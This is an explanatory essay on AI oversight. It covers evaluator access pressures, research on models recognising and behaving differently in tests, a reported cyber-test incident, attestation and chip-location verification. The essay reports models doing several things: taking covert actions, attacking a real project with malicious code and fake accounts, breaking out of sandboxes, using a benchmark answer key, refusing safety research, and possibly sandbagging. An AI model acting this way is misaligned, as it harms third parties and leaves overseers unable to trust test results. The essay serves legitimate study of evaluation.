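Some promises about testing have had less effect on releases. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards, which the company disputes. Evaluators could have helped settle the factual question of whether the model could work independently for long periods, but not the question of what the framework meant. The September accord includes a promise to let outsiders test a model, but not a promise to wait for the result.

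### Access as leverage

Evaluators have told the California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they must be careful if they want developers to give them access again. Losing access can harm an evaluator more than losing a fee.

Suppose an evaluator expects $1 million in profit from next year's contract. It values the access at another $3 million, because access attracts donors and makes its research possible. A harshly worded report would raise the chance of losing both by 25 percentage points.

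| Situation | What the evaluator could lose | Expected cost of the harsh wording |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the fee | $4 million | $1 million |
| It refuses the fee | $3 million | $750,000 |
| It refuses the fee, and most donors would stay without the access | $1 million | $250,000 |

In this invented example, refusing payment removes only a quarter of the pressure. Having donors who would support the evaluator even without the access removes more of it.

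METR has taken both steps to some extent. It says that donations fund it, while developers provide free access and computing credits. OpenAI did not pay METR for investigating the Hugging Face attack. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. METR used $400,000 in free credits for the Hugging Face investigation, which is about 0.6% of the new commitments, so it could now afford to buy such credits.

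A developer can refuse an outside evaluator access to an unreleased model, however well funded the evaluator is. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, so it can't closely follow every leading developer at once. Donors may also give to METR because it works inside the leading companies, in which case losing access would reduce its funding.

Anthropic directly pays Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, though Anthropic said in a blog post that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot but uses the company's computing power and offices.

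The pressure probably affects reports of specific flaws less than other criticisms, because a developer can fix a flaw and say that the evaluation worked. A developer has less reason to welcome a judgement that its managers ignore warnings or that it should not have released a model, and such a judgement could help someone who is suing the company. These judgements are also harder to prove, so an evaluator can soften them without writing anything false.

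An evaluator might also avoid asking for records that it expects the developer to withhold. Transluce has promised to publish which of its requests OpenAI declined. This makes refusals more embarrassing for OpenAI, but readers will not learn about requests Transluce decided not to make.

Giving developers time to fix problems before publication protects users from attackers who would exploit an open flaw. The companies in *Gender Shades* also had advance notice. But if the period is long, the model may be on sale before the public reads the criticism, and the company can say it has already solved the problem.

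METR has nevertheless published findings that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. Besides its reports on OpenAI, it described in November how Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development, which NPR says alarmed some people in the field. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR after two critical reports. Critical evaluators can therefore keep their access, at least while the public is watching and a refusal would look bad. Readers can't tell whether an evaluator has toned down a report, so the published record can't show how often this happens.

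California's advisers were already considering mandatory embedded verifiers under Executive Order N-9-26. A legal right of access would remove much of the developer's leverage. Until evaluators have that right, they could deposit their draft reports with a neutral body before the developer sees them. Researchers could later compare the drafts with the published versions, count the criticisms that had disappeared, and check whether more of them concerned the company's managers than its models.

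## How models behave when they recognise a test

Even an evaluator with full access to a model has to assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. But many current models can tell the two apart at least some of the time, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that is more careful when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, no matter who runs or pays for the test.

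"Awareness" is a loose word here. The argument that Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) make in *The Evaluation Differential* requires only that signs of a test change what a model does. They stress that they aren't claiming models are aware in any philosophical sense.

### Learning to pass by accident

Chinese developers deliberately train their chatbots to refuse to answer the questions on a state test. A model can also learn to satisfy a verifier without its developer intending it, because developers train models partly on invented situations that resemble safety tests and reward safe responses.

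Suppose 1,000 situations in training tempt a model to misbehave, and 980 of them look artificial. A model that behaves well in all of them earns 1,000 rewards, while one that behaves well only when a situation looks artificial earns 980. The difference is so small that training may produce either habit.

Anthropic found signs that test recognition grew during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" became stronger. Anthropic suspects that the model's ethical principles become more prominent in its reasoning when it recognises a test, and doubts that it was trying to fool anyone.

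Research on open models also shows that training strengthens their recognition of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared successive stages of the Olmo models, whose developers publish each stage. The earliest version already distinguished tests from ordinary conversations internally. The distinction became clearer after the developers trained the model on example answers, then stayed about the same. These results do not show that rewarding good behaviour in artificial situations makes models behave better in tests.

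### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, and a model that does mention it may still behave as it otherwise would. Researchers therefore need to measure recognition, mentions of the test and changes in behaviour separately.

Researchers can measure recognition by asking a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models this way, and 24 did better than chance. A model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

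Some of these models were mainly recognising the format. On prompts that separated a benchmark's usual format from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. A model that recognises tests by their multiple-choice format may therefore miss one written as an ordinary email.

Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside the model. Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in each of six open models that separated tests from ordinary prompts, with a best score above 0.7 on the same scale. But when they gave the models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had noticed the test. The internal pattern also barely predicted which responses would mention a test. They derived it from only 16 pairs of prompts, so a better one might predict more.

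Anthropic's models show a similar gap between tests and real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the company's finding that internal signs of test recognition appeared in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends, Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion in roughly 9% of transcripts. These figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an evaluator who counts only voiced suspicion will miss many cases of recognition.

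### Evidence that behaviour changes

Some of the most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of covert actions, in which a model secretly does something its developer or user did not want. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the work, covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' written reasoning about a possible test, and rarer when they added such reasoning. Because the researchers changed the belief itself, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between models that happen to differ in their awareness of being tested.

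The same project trained models not to scheme. They then took covert actions less often, but they also became better at recognising their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the test.

Anthropic did a comparable experiment on Sonnet 4.5, which had called out a test or refused to go along with it about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to fake situations, the model mentioned tests much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good results. Some of the change may also have been a side effect of the suppression, since Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions of this kind can make a model's answers worse in general.

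Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, changing only the description of the situation. They used another model to judge whether each response complied.

| What the prompt said about the situation | Average share of harmful requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

The models behaved better when the prompt mentioned a grader, as we would expect if recognising a test improves their behaviour. But they behaved slightly better still when the prompt said the situation was real. Any reminder that the answer matters may make a model more careful, even if it doesn't suggest a test. Calling a situation hypothetical made some models behave worse, and raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one of them.

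Most models' behaviour changed little. When a model judged the responses, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect. A cruder method, which searched the responses for keywords, found only one. An evaluator who scores responses badly can therefore miss a change in behaviour.

### Evidence that it often doesn't

In May 2026, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reported experiments on eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5. They used four benchmarks of 500 questions each, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In some runs, they inserted a sentence about a possible test into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In others, they removed such sentences and had the model reason again. For comparison, they inserted unrelated remarks in the same places.

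Most of the effects were small. Inserting a sentence a third of the way through the reasoning changed almost nothing on any benchmark. When models mentioned a test unprompted, their answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points from answers to the same questions that didn't mention one.

The average shift was largest when the sentence about a test was at the very start of the reasoning. On political questions, the models then moved 11.3 points towards answers that took no side. The researchers think models settle on an answer early, so a later remark about a test doesn't change it.

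Some models changed more than the average suggests, because shifts in different directions partly cancel out. With the inserted sentence, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B moved 26 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models became more neutral. These individual shifts matter to someone who wants to certify one particular model.

### Why the studies disagree

In these experiments, Anthropic suppressed internal representations, whereas Knecht and colleagues edited sentences. If a model has already recognised a test without saying so, inserting a sentence that says so adds little. Deleting such a sentence may not remove the recognition either. In Knecht and colleagues' experiment, models often brought up the test again after the researchers deleted the first mention, sometimes in all 20 attempts.

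The studies also tested different models. Most of the evidence for large effects on safety comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, while the study that found small effects used only open-weight models. Developers train these models on different material, so a result for one family may not hold for another.

An effect can also be small because the model rarely misbehaves in the first place. If a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when nothing suggests a test, the rate can fall by only 2 percentage points, even if the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. A researcher would call this a small shift, although the test would have hidden all of the misbehaviour. The safety and alignment benchmarks in the May study already had low rates of bad answers. Answers about political opinions could change more, which may be one reason they showed the biggest average change.

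Nayan and colleagues compared several measures across their open models and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. So an auditor cannot use a single awareness score to decide how much to distrust a model's results.

### Comparing tests with real work

If a model can't tell a test from real work, it can't be behaving well because it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to build such tests and then checked whether it had succeeded. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started from records of how the institute's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They summarised the tasks and staged them again with a version of Petri they had modified to imitate Claude Code closely. In Petri, one AI model simulates both the user and the results of the tested model's actions.

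The researchers then showed models one real and one staged transcript and asked which came from a test. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The real transcripts all came from one model at one organisation, so the tests may imitate other work less convincingly.

The tests that mattered most for safety were easier to recognise. In these, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had a chance to sabotage safety research. The models' responses often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject as signs of a test. Making the simulated workplace more realistic can't solve this problem, because people rarely give models such tasks in real life, so even a real one would look somewhat like a test.

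Across all the scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3% respectively. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect one.

These rates also depend on how researchers count them. In Petri, the model running the test can rewind a conversation and try a different approach when the tested model becomes suspicious. Counting only the final attempt would have selected the conversations with the least suspicion, so the researchers averaged over all the attempts.

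Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research that the models described as concerning. The institute's staff saw two similar refusals in their everyday work, one of them when asking for some text to be formatted. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that these refusals weren't purely a product of the test.

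### The attack of July 2026

The UK institute found a different problem when a test was less isolated from the real world than the models assumed. In July 2026, it asked several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had left them connected to the internet and switched off their cybersecurity safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the company's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs.

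In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed and caused no known harm. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise to the model's summary of its earlier work. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

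A model's answer to a question about its situation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, even though real programmers commonly use them. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks even through faulty reasoning, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

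### Why newer models attacked less

To see how common this behaviour was, the institute tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, with several runs of each. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not attacking in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
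| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly that an attack would be wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5's was mostly that it would be difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's reasoning might attack more often. Opus 4.8's 8% could also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory before the end of most runs.

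Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They also said much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs. The institute can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising what it was testing. Both explanations may be partly true, as Anthropic found with Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic faces the same uncertainty about its latest models. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by breaking out of the environment. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Anthropic, this makes their behaviour in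 real settings harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought the targets were fake, its 32% figure could overstate the danger in real use. That would not fully excuse the attacks, because the targets were outside the exercise either way. In an earlier round of testing, the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were part of the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model still occasionally attacked other systems.

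Recognising a test can therefore bias the result in either direction. A model that suspects it is being judged may hold back, while one that believes its target is simulated may act more freely. Consistent with this, Nayan and colleagues found that mentioning a grader reduced compliance with harmful requests, while calling the situation hypothetical sometimes increased it.

### What a certificate can claim

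Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use:

ED = P_T − P_D

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and is certified to scheme in no more than 10% of real uses. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, meaning that the model schemes less often in tests than in real use, the real rate is 5 + 20, or 25%, which is above the certified limit even though the test result was below it.

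Repeating the same test doesn't show whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because it measures only how often the model misbehaves in test-like situations. Mixing test-like and realistic situations doesn't show this either if the auditor reports only one average. With an equal mix, a model that never misbehaves in test-like situations and always does in realistic ones gets 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The auditor has to report the two rates separately.

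How much a test supports a certificate depends on what the certificate claims.

| Claim | What a behavioural test can establish |
|---|---|
| The model is capable of this attack | Enough, if it carried out the attack in the test |
| It attempted no attack in 300 runs under these conditions | Enough, if the certificate describes the conditions |
| It will attempt an attack in fewer than 1% of real tasks | Not enough without evidence that it behaves similarly in real use |
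| It has no harmful tendencies | Not enough, since no test covers every situation |

Even the attack rate under test conditions is uncertain. Opus 5.5 attempted no attack in 300 runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% if the runs were independent. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the institute ran each of 100 scenarios three times, and repeats of the same scenario may not be independent.

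Harmful behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than its absence. Models sometimes mistake real use for a simulation, which weakens a developer's objection that the model knew the test situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They recommend that evaluators take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. A certificate should still mention if the evaluator had switched off the safeguards, as the UK institute had, because the released product may block an attack the model attempts.

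Models that recognise a test of ability can also distort its results. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a web research benchmark, found the answer key and used it, so its score partly measured how well it could identify the benchmark. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less dangerous than it is.

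Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes test scenarios that Anthropic bases on real internal transcripts. Anthropic doesn't think realistic tests are enough. Its *Risk Report* (2026) says the assessment is limited by the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

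Data from actual use can show whether a test result holds outside the test. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 randomly chosen real tasks and find unauthorised actions in 20. If the reviewers catch 80% of these, the true number is about 25, or 0.25%. A developer whose tests had found a rate of 0% would then know that the tests had missed something. The certificate could give both rates, along with how often the model's output in each setting expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

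However, models get few chances to do something catastrophic in real use, so even a large sample of it may reveal little about how they would behave if they got one. Reviewers can also miss incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in an earlier incident. After several Claude models reached real systems during other cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as severe, but that result also depends on how well Claude can detect such incidents.

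An evaluator can also decline to give an opinion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that did so in 2026 because a frontier model's output referred to tests too often for the results to be reliable. A law that requires a yearly certificate should allow evaluators to do this. Otherwise, an evaluator with inconclusive results must either pass a model it can't judge or fail one that may be safe.

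## Hardware attestation: Apple's private AI servers and checks on chip location

Even a reliable test result is of little use to customers if the company replaces the model or the software around it the next day. Hardware attestation can expose such a change because a chip in the server, rather than a manager or an auditor, signs the record of what is running.

### How a server proves what it runs

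A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same hash as the first. Remote attestation uses this property in four steps.

1. When the server starts, a security chip calculates the hash of the software it loads.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the server's operator can't read.
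3. The customer's device verifies the signature and looks for the hash on a public list.
4. If the hash is there, the device sends its data, encrypted so that only that server can read it.

Suppose a company promises not to keep users' questions, and then an engineer changes one line of the program. The hashes below are made up and shortened.

| | Version on the public list | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
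| Line of code | `save_questions = False` | `save_questions = True` |
| Hash | 7c1e…a904 | d25b…3f68 |
| What the phone does | Sends the question | Sends nothing |

The company can't make the changed server report the old hash, because the chip calculates the hash itself and the company doesn't have the key to sign a false one.

This proves which program the server loaded, not that the program is safe. If the company adds the second version to the public list, the phone will accept it, so someone has to read the listed software. The record can also be incomplete. If the program reads the setting from a separate file that the chip doesn't hash, the company can change that file without changing the hash.

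The same method could cover a model's weights. An auditor could publish the hash of the model it tested, and customers could then verify that they were getting that model. They still wouldn't know whether the model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it did in the test.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to a server. The server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so encryption alone can't stop the server's operator from reading it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical description from June 2024, explains how the company tried to prevent this. Apple promises that its servers use the data only to answer the request and then delete it, and that even Apple staff can't see it.

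Apple has to enter the hash of new server software in a public log before that software can receive requests, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. Apple has also promised to publish the software within 90 days. No law requires either step. The iPhone enforces the logging requirement by encrypting each request so that only servers running software from the log can read it. The servers can't load new code after they start, and an outside company relays the requests to hide where they come from. This makes it hard to send one person's requests to a server that someone has tampered with.

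Besides reading the log, outsiders can test the server software themselves. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac run the software, modify it and look for weaknesses. Apple has published the source code for some important components, but not for all of the software. It pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

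The log prevents a company from changing its server software secretly. Suppose a cloud company would gain $5 million by secretly storing users' questions and would lose $50 million in business if the public found out. On ordinary servers, only a leak would reveal the practice. If the chance of a leak is 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million, which is less than the gain. If the company has to log and publish the changed software, and researchers have a 60% chance of finding the code that stores the questions, the expected loss rises to $30 million, which is far more than the gain.

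But the chance of detection rises only if people look, so the tools and rewards matter. Outsiders may also see only a hash of the software for the first 90 days. A company could therefore collect questions for up to three months before anyone could read the code that did it, though it could not later deny which software it had run.

### What outsiders found

Soon after the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits praised much of the design but noted in *PCC* (2024) that Apple in effect owns the attestation keys. The signature therefore protects users better against an outside attacker than against Apple, which could in principle certify a machine built to give false answers. Apple makes this harder by having an unaffiliated observer monitor the inspection of each server before issuing a certificate.

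Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes a flaw, discovered later, that let an attacker add files to a server while it was starting. These files could make the server send an outside computer internal records, including which app had made a request and how long the prompt was. The attestation covered the approved software but not the added files, which correspond to the separate settings file in the example above. The altered server therefore looked the same as a clean one.

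The researcher who found the flaw tested it only in Apple's simulated server and received $150,000. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker would have needed a privileged position in the network, and Apple has fixed the problem. The flaw shows that a valid signature can hide a change. But an outsider found it with tools Apple had provided for this purpose, and most cloud companies offer nothing similar.

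In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run the system in Google's data centres, on chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation of parts that could leak users' data depends on keys from at least two independent vendors. One vendor therefore could not fake the attestation alone, which partly answers Trail of Bits' objection. Apple still approves all the software. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

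Meta and Google have built similar systems. Meta uses Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute in 2025. Like Apple's system, they mainly protect users' data and don't show whether a model is safe.

There is little evidence on how attestation changes developers' behaviour. Apple chose to build its system and wrote the rules, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a company reluctant to commit itself would act. Nobody outside Apple knows whether its engineers have dropped a change because they would have had to log it. Researchers could use the log to track how quickly Apple publishes each release and whether it removes risky features after outsiders object. There is a strong argument that attestation makes it harder for companies to make silent changes, but that argument does not show whether they have behaved differently as a result.

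### What governments could verify

Privacy is one of the easier things to attest to, because the user only needs to know what happens to a request. A government, by contrast, may want to know whether a company in another country is training a forbidden model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines such questions for five families of possible agreements between countries.

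Some of these agreements resemble older ones about sharing sensitive information or materials, and the researchers think they would be about as easy to verify. Rules about what a computer calculates are harder to verify, because an inspector standing next to an AI server can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

| What someone wants to verify | Current state, according to the Oxford researchers |
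|---|---|
| Computations that aren't very sensitive | Possible now on a limited scale, using features of recent Nvidia chips |
| Computations that involve a state's or company's most important secrets | Needs major investment in secure data centres and perhaps a few years of intense work |

The researchers are cautiously optimistic, but they doubt that industry alone will reach the level of secrecy that states demand in arms control. Attestation also covers only participating machines, so it can't reveal hidden computers, which an audit at AAL-4, the highest assurance level, would have to rule out.

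### How timing limits a chip's location

US rules restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that a shell company usually imports chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A Financial Times investigation cited in the article found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

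To verify a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server can't exceed

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and t is the time until the reply arrives.

Suppose a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in Singapore after 6 milliseconds. It must be within 900 km of Singapore, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre, where light is slower. A smuggler can't get around this by leaving another computer in Malaysia to answer, because that computer lacks the chip's key, and forwarding the message to China and back would take too long.

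A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy. The method is also less useful near a border. If a server in Hanoi received the same 6-millisecond reply, the area where the chip could be would include much of southern China.

### From optional software to a requirement

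Nvidia developed its own location software in 2025. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software estimated a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and customers could choose whether to install it. Optional software is unlikely to catch smugglers, who have no reason to install it. A missing signal also isn't suspicious if most honest customers don't send one.

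On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for customers that don't comply. The rule may not cover a shell company that never claims to be a cloud provider.

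The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to Congress. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify about smuggling, and lawmakers were deciding whether to make tracking compulsory. In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told senators he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He maintained that the company had followed the export rules.

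### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to detect when advanced chips sent abroad end up in places such as China. An early text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists three main methods and would let the Commerce Department accept others.

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Periodic inspections or inventories | A company that knows the date can prepare for the visit |
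| Signed statements from an American company that operates the chips | They depend on the company's records and honesty |
| Timed signals from a landmark server | The chip has to be online, and its key has to stay secret |

Rehman (2026) makes the first objection about the March 2026 version of the bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation of repeated audits, announcing audit dates also let cheating companies escape.

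The March text, as Rehman quotes it, gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and limits it to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. That wording gives chipmakers a reason to describe tracking as difficult. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "potentially infeasible" that month. But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

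The bill isn't law yet. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Supporters think tracking would allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without tracking, the government must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. It is plausible that tracking would allow more trade if officials approve more sales once they can see where chips go, but the bill doesn't require them to.

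In October, before its change of policy, Nvidia argued that the number of smuggled chips was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Other opponents worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new features. China's internet regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as back doors into secure systems, which Nvidia denies.

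A timed reply doesn't by itself let anyone control a chip, and the bill would only locate chips. But Foster plans a stricter proposal for next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Whoever issued the licences could then disable a chip by withholding its licence, which is close to what the Chinese government says it fears.

Chinese companies could legally get around the export rules even if chip tracking were perfect, because they can rent chips in other countries. A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check while a company in Beijing used it to train a model. Congress is therefore considering separate rules on remote access, which the Commerce Department began restricting in November.

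### Chips designed to stay under a limit

Nvidia's response to earlier export rules shows how a company can design chips to fall below a numerical limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted chips that both exceeded a limit on processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It made a similar version of its next chip and called it the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train its V3 model.

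A year later, the government dropped the condition on data exchange and tightened the one on performance, which ended sales of both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the official performance measure, just below a limit of 2,400.

This was legal, and the second rule did have an effect, since the H20 had only about 15% of the processing performance of Nvidia's H100. But the rule didn't measure memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which helps when a model is answering users. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in 2025, then agreed to grant them that July, as Introl's *AI Export Controls* recounts.

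Under a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule in force since January 2026, an independent laboratory in the United States must verify the performance of some advanced chips before Nvidia may ship them to China. The buyer must also show that it has adequate security procedures, which is harder to verify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that shell companies can hide who receives the chips and that buyers can pass them on after import.
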